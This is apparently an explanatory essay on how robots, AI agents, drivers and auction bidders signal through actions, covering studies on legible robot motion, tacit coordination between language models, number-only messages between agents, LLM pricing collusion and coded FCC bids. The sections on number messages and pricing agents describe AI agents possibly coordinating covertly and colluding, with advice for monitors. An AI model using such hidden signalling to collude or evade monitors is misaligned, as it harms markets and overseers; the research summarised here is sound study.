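Lo and colleagues compared their planner with a version of legible motion by having a robot guide each participant to the second of two classroom doors. The robot began to curve away from the first door after about four seconds with legible motion, and made a smaller, shorter shift after about six seconds with their planner. Sixteen people took part, but Lo and colleagues left three out of the analysis because the robot had moved jerkily in more than one of their trials.

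| Five-point rating | Legible motion | New planner | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 2.92 | 3.82 | 0.028 |
| Fluent to team with | 3.33 | 4.00 | 0.05 |
| Efficient | 3.40 | 4.22 | 0.09 |
| Intelligent | 3.58 | 3.85 | 0.63 |
| Confidence in its ability | 4.25 | 4.25 | 1.00 |

The new planner scored at least as well on all 18 questions. On combined scales, participants found its motion significantly more predictable, more socially appropriate and clearer about its intent. The last result surprised the researchers, since legible motion is designed to make intent clear. They had seen many participants follow the legible robot into the middle of the corridor and turn to look at it, perhaps out of confusion.

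The study didn't include a robot that went straight, so we can't tell whether the small shift helped or whether participants just disliked the large one. The practice trial may also have favoured the new planner, because all participants first followed a robot that used it. Lo and colleagues measured clarity with a questionnaire, whereas the tea experiment timed people's guesses.

### A car that tests the other driver

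The cup-fetching robot and the guide both reveal what they intend to do. A robot can also move to learn about a person. In 2016, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues developed a planner that lets a self-driving car find out what kind of driver it has met. At an intersection, for example, the car can edge forward to see whether the other driver slows.

At each step, the planner maximises a sum of this form:

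expected drop in uncertainty about the driver + λ × ordinary driving reward

The second term covers goals such as making progress and avoiding collisions, and λ sets their weight. An example shows why edging forward can be useful. Suppose the car initially assigns equal probability to the driver being attentive or distracted, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If it waits at the line, both kinds of driver carry on as before, so it gains no information. If it edges forward, an attentive driver slows 90 per cent of the time and a distracted one 20 per cent.

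If the driver slows, the probability that he is attentive rises from 0.50 to 0.82, and if he doesn't, it falls to 0.11. On average, the probe reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.6 bits, a gain of about 0.4 bits of information. The collision term matters because the probe is most dangerous with a driver who doesn't react.

Sadigh and colleagues tested the method in simulation and with people in a driving simulator. The car estimated a driver's state significantly better when it probed than when it only watched. This is evidence that a machine can listen, and it probes to prompt a response it can listen to. The lone learner in Movellan's model makes sounds for a similar reason.

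The driver also learns from the probe. A car that edges forward is probably trying to cross, and one that stops again may wait. He can brake early to let it go or hold his speed to refuse. If he does either so that the car will detect it, and the car then goes or waits accordingly, information passes both ways. But if he slows only to avoid a crash, he is responding without signalling. Telling some drivers that the other car can't detect their speed would help distinguish signalling from merely responding.

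Repeated encounters could make the probe less informative. If drivers learn that the car always backs off when they don't slow, attentive drivers may stop slowing, and the car will mistake them for distracted ones. A planner that treats a driver's habits as fixed can't predict this change, so the car needs to learn how people respond to being tested as well as what kind of drivers they are.

### Doing a task and showing it

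People also change what they do when they want an observer to learn from it. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing* (2016), asked some participants to complete a task and others to show it to a partner. In their first experiment, players moved around a grid with three possible goals, two of them on the right, one above the other. To reach the upper one, a player could go right and then up, or up and then right. Going up first is clearer, because going right first would also suit the lower goal.

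For each of the two goals where the researchers' model predicted a difference, players had three chances to take the clearer path. Those who were showing took it 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 times for those who were only doing the task. The players who were showing also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, which the model hadn't predicted.

The second experiment used rules a learner could apply elsewhere. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or deduct 2 points, so there were eight possible sets of rules. The 58 players whose data the researchers analysed knew the rules and earned points for reaching a goal. Half also learned that a partner would watch their moves, play on a different grid and add to their bonus by doing well.

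Players who were demonstrating the rules visited a wider range of safe colours and sometimes went back and forth between them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the other players. Walking in circles doesn't help a player reach the goal, but it lets an observer infer that the tiles are safe. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program worked out the rules better from these demonstrations, even though it modelled players as only doing the task.

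The two groups won similar numbers of points, so showing hardly lowered players' scores. Players lost no points for extra steps on safe tiles, and the experiment therefore doesn't measure how much people would give up to inform someone. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) included a harder task in which players lost a point for every step. Some tiles could carry a player over dangerous squares but didn't always work. A player could show what such a tile was for by attempting a risky jump, even if it failed, as long as the observer recognised the attempt. Of the models that Ho and colleagues compared, only the one in which players planned for an observer who could recognise attempts predicted how people acted.

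To find out whether human observers benefited, Ho and colleagues showed other people the 464 demonstrations from the coloured-tile task. They told some observers, but not others, that the player was communicating. The odds of judging a colour correctly were about 1.5 times as high when the player had been showing, and about 1.14 times as high when observers knew to expect communication. For an observer who would otherwise be right 80 per cent of the time, these changes would raise accuracy to about 86 and 82 per cent respectively.

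Being told that a player was communicating raised observers' confidence about as much as seeing a better demonstration did, but it improved their accuracy far less. An observer who expects communication might therefore be overconfident, especially when the player isn't trying to teach. The experiment showed no clear sign that this expectation helped less with ordinary play than with real demonstrations, but it doesn't establish how a robot that relied more heavily on the expectation would perform.

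### When the robot expects a lesson

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse for a robot to mistake ordinary behaviour for teaching or teaching for ordinary behaviour. They call a robot "literal" if it assumes people are only doing a task, and "pedagogic" if it assumes they are teaching.

In one example, a robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed and has to infer from watching someone walk whether the grass is allowed too. If grass is allowed, a person who is just walking is equally likely to choose either surface, but a person who is teaching always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

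Suppose that grass is allowed half the time and the robot sees someone on the pavement. A literal robot puts the probability that grass is allowed at one third, because the person might have preferred the pavement. A pedagogic robot puts it at zero, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed.

This certainty matters when the robot has to act. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for a correct guess, 0 for a wrong guess and 0.8 for asking, which always gets the right answer but takes time. After seeing someone on the pavement, the literal robot asks and the pedagogic robot guesses. Their average scores are as follows.

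| Person | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Just walking | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four scores never fall in a different order in any game where person and robot share the same payoff, although some may be equal. If U is the payoff for a person and a robot, then

U(teaching, pedagogic) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(doing, literal) ≥ U(doing, pedagogic)

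The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot's policy is, by definition, the best one for a person who teaches. The second holds because a person who teaches a literal robot does at least as well as one who ignores the robot. The third holds because the literal robot's policy is the best one for a person who is only doing the task. A robot that mistakes teaching for ordinary behaviour therefore does at least as well as one that makes the opposite mistake.

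In the grass example, a pedagogic robot does better on average than a literal one if more than half the people it meets are teaching, so the proof doesn't show that every robot should be literal. The better choice depends on how often people teach and on whether their teaching resembles the robot's model of it.

Milli and Dragan examined both questions using the demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile task. They gave each robot a person's moves and checked whether it picked the right one of the eight sets of rules. As the proof predicts, a pedagogic robot watching people who were only doing the task was significantly less accurate than a literal robot watching people who were teaching.

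They also expected the pedagogic robot to do best with people who were teaching, but it did slightly, though not significantly, worse than the literal robot. When they replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better than the literal one. The problem was therefore that real teachers didn't behave like the modelled ones.

One reason is that people instructed to teach don't all do it in the same way. The model of ordinary behaviour better described 89.7 per cent of people who were only doing the task, but the teaching model better described only 70 per cent of those told to teach. In a simulation where 70 per cent of demonstrators taught and the rest only did the task, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate in that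 simulation, so people must depart from the teaching model in other ways too.

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the robot's inferences by giving it a more accurate model of people, one that mixed teaching with ordinary behaviour. The model predicted people's moves much better, but the robot's inferences didn't improve.

They use a small example with two goals, A and B, to explain how a less accurate model of people can help a robot infer their goals. Three people head for A, two by going left and one by taking the middle path. Six head for B, two by the middle path and four by going right. An accurate model expects a third of each group to take the middle path, so a robot that assumes the goals are equally common can't tell which goal a person on that path is heading for. A less accurate model reverses the proportions for B and expects two thirds of that group to take the middle path. A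 robot using this model guesses B for everyone on the middle path and is right about two of the three.

In this example, the wrong model helps because it makes up for another error: B is really twice as common as A in the sample. Correcting only one of the two errors can make a robot's conclusions worse. Designers should therefore test how well a robot infers what people want, not only how well it predicts what they will do.

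Milli and Dragan conclude that a literal robot may be the safer choice, and suggest making robots easier to teach rather than giving them more elaborate models of their teachers. The evidence for preferring a literal robot even with people who teach comes from one simple task, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The asymmetry between the two mistakes is better supported, by both the proof and the data.

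Designers could make a robot easier to teach by letting people see what it has understood. Ho and colleagues' demonstrators received no reply from a learner, so they couldn't correct a misunderstanding. A robot unsure whether to cross the grass could take a slow step towards it and pause, and the person could then wave it on or step in front of it. An experimenter could repeat this over many rounds and measure whether each side adjusts to the other. As a control, some participants should work with a robot that replays the pauses from someone else's session. If people teach the responsive robot differently, and it learns more from them, its replies are helping them teach.

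## Experiments with language-model agents

Someone teaching a robot has to guess how it will interpret a pause or a detour. A language-model agent has more background for interpreting such actions, because it has already learned many human conventions from a vast amount of human writing. Two copies of one model have also had the same training, so they may make matching choices without exchanging any information. An experimenter who sees them coordinate still has to find out whether either copy learned anything from the other's actions.

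### Agreement without any exchange

Suppose two copies of a model must name the same side of a coin, and each says "heads" 90 per cent of the time. They will match in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of rounds, compared with 50 per cent for two people who toss coins. If they must name different sides, they will succeed in only 18 per cent of rounds.

Schelling used the term focal point for an option that stands out to everyone, such as the river in his example of a military boundary. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, compared more than 20 models with people who had answered multiple-choice questions in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Earlier researchers had told these people to pick an answer, to guess what another person would pick, or to try to match a partner. The study measures agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen players give the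 same answer:

agreement = Σ m(m − 1) ÷ [n(n − 1)]

where n is the number of players and m is the number who chose a given option. If ten players split six, three and one among three options, agreement is (30 + 6 + 0) ÷ 90 = 0.4.

The main analysis used seven open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2 and GPT-oss families. The models agreed with each other more than people did when told only to pick an answer. This advantage shrank when the task was to guess or to match, and people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions. Much of the models' agreement therefore came from shared habits that were present even without an instruction to coordinate. Models from the same family agreed more than mixed groups did.

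More reasoning didn't help the models agree. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list. Asking for the option most culturally relevant to people raised the models' agreement to human levels or above.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested copies of 13 models in games with one round and no messages. Each copy was told only the payoffs and that the other players were running the same model. On the study's scale, −1 is the worst joint outcome, 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 is the best joint outcome. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of seven types of two-player game. Most of the 11 open-weight models scored above 0 in games that reward matching choices, but Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose differently.

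Sinishaw and colleagues attribute these failures to identical players having no way to break the tie. But GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the same type of game. Two copies with exactly the same information can't do better than choosing at random, so something probably distinguished them. The study labelled them Player 1 and Player 2, which may have been enough.

An experimenter can separate signalling from shared habits by giving one agent randomly chosen private information, such as a card, that its partner couldn't guess from training. Replacing the agent's actions with those from another round then shows whether the partner was using them. Pairing different models also helps, though they may have learned from much of the same text.

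### Ten numbers with no assigned meaning

In *When Numbers Start Talking* (October 2026), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues asked whether agents can use messages that consist only of numbers in four games. In Harmony, cooperating is always the better choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In Stag Hunt, a player does better by making the same choice as the other player, and in Snowdrift by making the opposite choice.

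The players were GPT-4o (November 2024), Mistral Large (December 2025), Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) and DeepSeek-V3, each paired with a copy of itself. Each agent's prompt described it as cooperative or selfish but did not include the other agent's disposition. The first agent sent a message, the second replied, and both saw the whole exchange before choosing an action.

In the main condition, agents had to send exactly ten numbers of up to three digits, with no explanation. Buscemi and colleagues compared this with several others:

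| Condition | Source of the messages |
|---|---|
| Instructed numbers | The agents, told to send each other a message |
| Uninstructed numbers | The agents, told only to output a random sequence |
| Injected numbers | A random-number generator |
| English | The agents, writing freely |
| None | No messages |

Each kind of number came in decimal and hexadecimal (base 16) versions, making eight conditions. The experiment also used three pairings of personalities, four types of game and four models. Each combination had 50 single-round games and 20 ten-round games, for a total of 26,880 games.

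The first measure was how predictable the numbers were. Normalised entropy is

−Σ p log p ÷ log k

where p is how often a given number appears and k is how many different numbers appear. It is 1 if all of them are equally common and falls towards 0 as one takes over. If one of four numbers appears 70 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent each, it is about 0.68. The results for GPT-4o in single-round games with decimal numbers were as follows.

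| Game | Instructed | Uninstructed | Injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | 0.449 | 0.955 | 0.980 |
| Snowdrift | 0.481 | 0.962 | 0.981 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.497 | 0.960 | 0.981 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.394 | 0.960 | 0.981 |

In every game, the agents produced numbers that were more predictable than the injected ones, for all four models. With Mistral Large and Claude Haiku 4.5, uninstructed numbers were sometimes about as predictable as instructed ones. An earlier version of the study, which Buscemi and colleagues released in January 2026, reported entropy only for GPT-4o and called the instructed numbers "covert communication". The October version drops that label for its own experiment and adds a test of whether receivers used the numbers.

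Numbers can be predictable without meaning anything, and many came from the payoffs in the prompt. In Harmony, where joint cooperation earns each player 5 points, 5 made up 65 per cent of GPT-4o's instructed decimals in single-round games. Two copies of the model that read the same payoffs can both repeat a 5 without having agreed on what it stands for.

Some numbers did reflect private information. In 18 of 50 Snowdrift games between a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o agent, the cooperative one sent ten 3s, the reward for joint cooperation, and the selfish one sent ten 5s, the reward for defecting alone. But the numbers did not reliably predict what an agent would do. In Stag Hunt, the most common exchange was ten 4s from the cooperative agent and ten 3s from the selfish one, after which the cooperative agent cooperated in nine games and defected in nine.

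### Whether receivers used the numbers

Buscemi and colleagues next tested whether an agent's choice depended on the most frequent number in the message it received. They ran the test separately for each model, game, pairing and number format, leaving out cases where the choice hardly varied or there were too few data. The table shows how many tests were significant. If choices did not depend on that number, about 5 per cent of the tests would still be significant by chance.

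| Numbers received | Single round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | 21 of 60 | 29 of 69 |
| Uninstructed | 23 of 57 | 12 of 63 |
| Injected | 0 of 53 | 3 of 61 |

Telling agents to communicate made their numbers more predictable. In single-round games, however, receivers' choices depended on those numbers about as often as on numbers from agents without that instruction. If receivers were using the latter numbers, those numbers were cues, because the agents producing them had not been told to inform anyone.

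The single-round results are meant to be the cleanest, because no history can influence both messages and choices. But each agent sees its own message before choosing. If the first agent's message affects both the second agent's reply and the first agent's own choice, that choice will be related to the reply even if the first agent ignores it. The comparison with noise doesn't rule this out, because the injected numbers don't depend on what either agent wrote and so can't create this pattern. Swapping the reply for one from another game while keeping everything else the same, as Lowe and colleagues recommend for trained agents, would show whether the reply itself affects the choice.

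One game gives clearer evidence that the second agent can read the first one's message. A cooperative agent sent the start of the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 55), in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The selfish agent replied with the same sequence from 2 onwards, added the next two terms, 89 and 144, and then defected.

The effect on cooperation differed by model. These examples are all from the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the DeepSeek figures are for the last of ten rounds.

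| Model and pairing | Cooperation | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, mixed | 34% with instructed decimals | 49% with no messages |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, both selfish | 53% with instructed decimals | 2% with English |
| DeepSeek-V3, both selfish | 96% with numbers of any kind | 18% with English |
| Mistral Large, both cooperative | 59% with injected numbers | 95% in other conditions |

Mistral Large cooperated less when it saw random numbers, although in single-round games the receiver test showed no sign that any model's choices depended on which numbers it received. A message can evidently change behaviour even if nobody gets information from its contents. A change in cooperation is therefore weak evidence of communication, and Buscemi and colleagues advise people who monitor agents to look at the structure of the messages instead.

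The numbers were explicit messages, not practical actions. The agents were instructed to communicate, so the results can't show whether they would start signalling on their own. Both players were always the same model, and the second always wrote after seeing the first one's message. Buscemi and colleagues list these instructions and the fixed order among the study's limits and don't claim that the agents shared a code.

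*From Signals to Structure* (2026) goes further in helping agents build a code. The sender describes objects using meaningless letters, and is told to give different objects different codes and to reuse whatever has worked. Like Galantucci's drawing pad, this setup lets researchers study how a code develops once everyone knows that the marks are messages.

### Responding to a rival's prices

A price is a practical action that a rival can observe. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple programs can learn by trial and error to charge more than competition would normally allow. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) asked whether this also happens when language models repeatedly set prices in the same market without being designed to collude.

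High prices alone would not show that language-model agents were responding to each other. Suppose two copies of a model set coffee prices for two cafés, which would charge £2 if they competed and £3 if they acted together. Both copies might start at £2.80 because their training data included many coffees at that price. If an experimenter sets one café's price to £2.20 for a day and the other agent lowers its price too, it is responding. But it may only be protecting its sales, so the two agents could be in a feedback loop without signalling.

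Signalling would be more plausible if an agent raised its price first and put up with having fewer customers for a while to get its rival to follow, much as the teachers in Hyndman and colleagues' study gave up earnings to change a partner's choices. An agent doing this should stop when its rival can't see the price. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) examines markets where the sellers are different language models, so agreement can't be explained by both sellers being copies of one model.

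### Waiting as information

In the card game The Mind, players can inform a partner only by when they play a card. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026) uses a two-player version with cards numbered from 1 to 100. The players start with one card each, then two each, and so on up to ten, and together must play all their cards in ascending order. They don't take turns and can't send messages. Each sees only their own cards, the cards already played and the time since the last play.

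If both players wait one second for each number, a player holding 40 who has seen no card played for 30 seconds can infer that the partner has no card below 30. Shared training can't reveal the cards, which are random, but it can give two copies of a model the same counting speed. They would then do well even if neither adjusted to the other. The study instead pairs people, language models and computer-use agents (programs that operate a computer through its screen) with artificial partners that follow different strategies. A player who only counts should do badly with a partner who waits longer, but one who notices the partner's timing can slow down.

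### Hanabi with language models

In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) had 17 language models play Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Each model played 40 games, ten for each team size from two to five players. Most of the models dated from 2025, so their scores don't show how well models from late 2026 would play.

With only a basic description of the game, the stronger reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, generally scored above 13 out of 25. Non-reasoning models generally scored below 10. When the prompt also listed what each card could still be and gave advice on strategy, the best averages were about 15 to 18, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced human players and more than 23 for specialised programs. Ramesh and colleagues let teams keep their points after running out of lives, whereas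 the trained agents described earlier would have received zero, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

In a third set-up, the models had to keep their own notes on what everyone knew. Compared with the second set-up, average scores fell by about 1.2 points for o3, 2.1 for Grok-3-mini and 3.7 for both o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A low score may therefore mean that a player lost track of the cards rather than misunderstood why a partner gave a hint.

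In the third set-up, teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3 points and teams of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9. Mixed teams, with one Grok-3-mini and the rest o4-mini, scored in between. In earlier work, by contrast, the scores of separately trained agents collapsed when they played together. Language models may avoid that collapse because they interpret hints in similar ways from the start. However, the evidence comes from only one pair of models, and the stronger player may also have raised the score by playing better itself.

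A total score also doesn't show whether players went beyond a hint's literal meaning. The benchmark *LLM-Hanabi* (2025) tests whether players can infer the reason for a hint. An experiment could isolate this ability by keeping the hint the same and changing what else the partner could have said. A player who takes hints literally would act the same either way.

### Working together with messages switched off

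In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave two agents a puzzle in which each knew only some of the rules for sorting objects into four bins. Each could reach only two of the bins and a shared area in the middle of the table. In some versions, the agents could offer information, ask for it or do both. In another, they could only move objects or pass.

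Peng and colleagues trained small open-weight models on solutions from a planning program. Without messages, Llama 3.1 8B solved 85 per cent of the puzzles. When it could ask for and share information, it solved 27 per cent, or 59 per cent if it also reasoned step by step. The silent agents had learned which moves were likely to work and kept trying bins until one was right; they hadn't found a way to signal with the objects. Qwen2.5 7B solved only 35 per cent without messages, so the result depended on the model as well as the puzzle.

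Peng and colleagues then had people play with the Llama 3.1 agents, which now had a program to filter out moves that broke the rules or conflicted with the information the agent had. They analysed 360 games with 30 people.

| | Agent can ask and tell | Agent can't communicate |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 92.2% | 91.1% |
| Average steps | 18.99 | 18.76 |
| Rejected placements per game | 1.92 | 3.64 |

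The difference in steps was not significant, but people found the silent agent more confusing (p = 0.045). When Peng and colleagues asked whether its information had been useful, participants often treated its moves as communication. They could learn something about the rules from a correct placement, but the agent's training had not rewarded it for informing a partner, so the placement was a cue. Participants tried to communicate with the silent agent about three times per game, as often as with the agent that could answer.

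## Observations of traffic, markets and working AI agents

The people in Peng and colleagues' games knew they were in a study, and the researchers decided whether their partner could answer. Drivers, bidders and petrol retailers have their own reasons for what they do, and more to lose if somebody misreads them. Observing them can show whether people use actions as signals when no experimenter has asked them to. But observers usually can't change one action and keep everything else the same, so they have to work out from the record which actions were signals.

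### Crossing the road

*Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) examines how often road users send explicit messages. The researchers watched pedestrians cross at six places in Leeds, Athens and Munich, all with a 50 km/h speed limit and no traffic lights. One observer watched the pedestrian while another watched the driver of an approaching vehicle. In 701 of the 989 crossings they recorded, the pedestrian and the vehicle approached the same stretch of road at about the same time.

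No driver honked, and only two flashed their headlights. Of the 475 drivers with data on hand gestures, 19 (4 per cent) made one. About 6 per cent of pedestrians gestured, but 89 per cent looked towards the vehicle.

The researchers also questioned 144 pedestrians just after they had crossed. In Leeds and Athens, people said they had relied more on cues from the vehicle, such as its speed and distance, than on anything the driver did. The Munich sample of 14 was too small to show a clear difference. Across the three cities, 27 per cent said they had used eye contact to show they meant to cross. The observers couldn't check this because they hadn't recorded eye contact, having found in trials that they couldn't be certain when it happened.

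About 70 per cent of the people questioned in Munich said they had stepped forward to show that they wanted to cross. A step towards the road also begins the crossing, so it is implicit communication if the pedestrian takes it partly to be seen.

Pedestrians have to interpret a slowing vehicle differently in different places. At the Leeds site, observers recorded 59 cases of a vehicle slowing for the observed pedestrian, 20 for other pedestrians and 116 for other traffic. A pedestrian who assumed that every slowing vehicle was giving way to her would have been right about 30 per cent of the time. At a zebra crossing in Munich, where pedestrians had priority, the figures were 52, one and three, so she would have been right about 93 per cent of the time. These percentages are approximate because a vehicle can slow for more than one reason. The observers also had to infer the reason, much as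 a pedestrian does.

The low count of explicit messages doesn't show how much implicit communication took place, because a driver who slows for a pedestrian may want her to notice or may just want to avoid hitting her. Lee and colleagues also expect more explicit messages on slower roads, and when two road users are close together or have both stopped.

Some designers want to add lights or sounds to automated vehicles to replace the driver's gestures. These would be explicit signals, but pedestrians can't rely on them until there is a convention for what they mean. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people rated the same pulsing light and fast sound as the best signal for both "I am giving way" and "I will start moving".

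### A self-driving car and a family at the kerb

In *The Halting Problem*, presented in 2023, Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen studied what happens when the approaching car has no human driver in control. They analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos (University of Copenhagen, 2023), studying short sequences in depth instead of counting events. Brown (2024) explained in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* that road users can combine elements of their behaviour to make and accept offers, make requests and show urgency.

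Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Self driving vehicles fall short on understanding social interactions* describes one of the failures. A family of four is standing at the edge of a residential street in the United States with no pedestrian crossing. A self-driving car approaches and slows down. The two adults wave it on, but it stops next to them for 11 seconds. The family begins to cross, but then the car starts to move and they jump back onto the pavement. Someone in the back seat opens the window and shouts an apology, explaining that the car is self-driving.

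Each of the family's moves makes sense if they took the car to be answering them. They could read its slowing as an offer to give way, which they declined by waving. A human driver who stops after such a wave usually means "No, you go first." After waiting 11 seconds, they had good reason to think the car would stay stopped, so they accepted the offer. The car's next movement contradicted what they had inferred.

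The video doesn't show why the car moved. Its software may have failed to detect the wave and treated the family only as obstacles. Or it may have detected that they were standing still and classified this as a sign that they didn't want to cross. It could also have classified the wave correctly but been slow to act on it. A car that edges forward to test how people react, like the one in Sadigh and colleagues' simulator experiments, might look much the same from the kerb. Inside Autonomous Vehicles quotes Brown's view that the case shows an inability to understand social interactions. That describes the result well, but engineers would need the car's records to find out which part of the system failed.

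People may be more likely to upload videos of unusual or embarrassing drives, so the study can't show how often such failures occur. The footage dates from 2023 or earlier, so it is weak evidence of how well the driverless cars of 2026 give way.

*It's just another car driving* (Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with US residents who share public roads with driverless cars. Interviews, unlike video, can reveal how people interpret a car's movements. But someone who says a car let her cross may be wrong about why it stopped, just as the car driver at the bridge was wrong about the pothole. To measure how well people interpret current cars' movements, researchers would need to compare when each car's software planned to yield with when pedestrians began to cross.

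### Auction bids that named a market

Auctions can leave a more complete record than traffic does. Between August 1996 and January 1997, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio in the United States, auctioned three licences for mobile phone services in each of 493 local markets. Bidding on all 1,479 licences stayed open until a round passed without a new bid on any of them. After each round, the FCC published every bid and the company that had made it.

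In a spectrum auction, a company might bid on a licence to win it, to make a rival pay more, to stay active and so keep its right to bid later, or to warn the rival to leave another licence alone. Other bidders could find it hard to tell these motives apart. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes how some companies apparently made their meaning clearer. Each market had a number of up to three digits, and companies bid in whole dollars, so a company could end a bid of several hundred thousand dollars with another market's number at almost no extra cost.

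The Department of Justice's *United States v. Omnipoint Corp.; United States v. 21st Century Bidding Corp* (1998) gives an example with two companies, Omnipoint and NextWave. Before round 167, NextWave had the highest bids for licences in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, and Toledo, Ohio (market number 444), and Omnipoint had the highest bid in Salisbury, Maryland. The table shows every bid on the three licences from round 167 on, in dollars.

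| Round | Omnipoint's bids | NextWave's bids |
|---|---|---|
| 167 | None | Salisbury: 51,000 |
| 168 | Toledo: 1,251,015 | None |
| 169 | None | Toledo: 1,377,001 |
| 170 | Toledo: 1,515,002; Salisbury: 67,444 (withdrawn); Lancaster: 513,444 (withdrawn) | None |
| 171 | Salisbury: 66,444; Lancaster: 512,444 | Salisbury: 68,000; Lancaster: 514,000 |

In round 170, Omnipoint outbid NextWave in Toledo and placed bids ending in 444 in the other two markets, then withdrew those two bids in the same round. In round 171, it placed slightly lower bids ending in 444 in both markets, but NextWave outbid it and took the two licences. Neither company bid on any of the three licences again.

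According to the Department of Justice, Omnipoint was offering to leave Lancaster and Salisbury to NextWave if NextWave gave up Toledo. The Department alleged that NextWave understood the offer and accepted it by no longer bidding in Toledo, although it was willing to pay more. To stay in, NextWave would have had to bid about 10 per cent more than Omnipoint, or roughly $1.67 million. When Omnipoint saw that NextWave hadn't made that bid, it stopped bidding in Lancaster and Salisbury.

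The withdrawals made the message easier to recognise. A bid is a practical action because it can win a licence, but a bid that a company withdraws at once can't. In this it resembles the van driver's stop fifty metres before the bridge. Cramton and Schwartz point out that withdrawing can get a rival's attention without making the rival pay more to recover the licence. The digits then identify the market, like an explicit message attached to a practical action. They state terms that the parties to Schelling's tacit bargaining would have to leave unstated.

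If the allegations are correct, both companies acted partly to signal to the other, and each changed its bidding in response to what the other did. The evidence about Omnipoint is stronger than the evidence about NextWave. Four bids ending in 444 are hard to explain any other way, but NextWave's silence in Toledo would have looked the same if it had decided that the licence was too expensive. No court settled the question. Omnipoint accepted an order against coded bids and anticompetitive agreements without a trial or admitting anything.

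The Department of Justice sued two other companies at the same time. In *Justice Department Sues Three Firms Over FCC Auction Practices* (1998), it described their coded bids as invitations not to compete, as clear as those made in person or by phone.

### Finding signals among 23,157 bids

A bid could end in a market's number without being a signal. The markets were numbered from 1 to 493, so if companies had chosen their last three digits at random, nearly half of all bids would have ended in a market's number. Cramton and Schwartz ignored 1,551 bids that ended in 1, because the bidders were probably trying to beat a rival by a dollar rather than referring to market 1 (Aberdeen, South Dakota). One company, NorthCoast, ended many of its bids in 011 as a sort of signature.

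Cramton and Schwartz searched for a pattern of behaviour as well as for numbers in the bids. Suppose company A wants a licence in one market and company B has just outbid it there. A then bids on a licence that B holds in a second market, where A has shown no interest for ten rounds, while continuing to bid in the first. This looks like retaliation, whatever digits A uses. After some early rounds that produced too many matches to be useful, a computer search found 559 bids that fitted the pattern. They checked these by hand and counted 37 episodes of apparent signalling, some lasting several rounds.

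| Type of retaliation | Episodes | Company won the licence it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| With a market number | 23 | 12 |
| Without a market number | 14 | 7 |

Codes seem to have made little difference to the success rate, which was 52 per cent with them and 50 per cent without. This may be because the pattern of bids was often clear enough already. The comparison is weak, however, because there were few episodes, companies chose when to use a code, and the researchers' counting rules affected the result. They excluded some uncoded bids that worked very quickly, since these might have been coincidences, and some that failed and that the company didn't repeat.

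In one episode, a company repeated a signal until it worked. USWest and McLeod were both bidding in Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. In round 59, USWest bid $313,378 for a licence that McLeod held in Waterloo, Iowa, ending the bid with Rochester's market number. McLeod took the licence back for $345,000, $58,000 more than its earlier bid, but then bid in Rochester again. USWest next bid $62,378 for McLeod's licence in Marshalltown, Iowa. McLeod stopped bidding in Rochester, and USWest won the licence there.

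### How the rules changed

The FCC changed how companies entered their bids so that they could no longer include codes. The FCC had already changed its software by the time the Department of Justice reached its settlements, according to RCR Wireless' *Carriers Say DOJ Consent Decrees Overpublicized Lawsuit Filings*. Bajari and Yeo (2008) describe this change and later ones in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*.

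| Auction | Possible bids | Names visible during the auction | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded bids, 1996–97 | Any whole number of dollars above a minimum | Yes | Allowed, with a penalty |
| Advanced Wireless Service, 2006 | A menu of nine amounts | Yes | In no more than two rounds |
| 700 MHz, 2008 | A menu of one or three amounts | No | In no more than two rounds |

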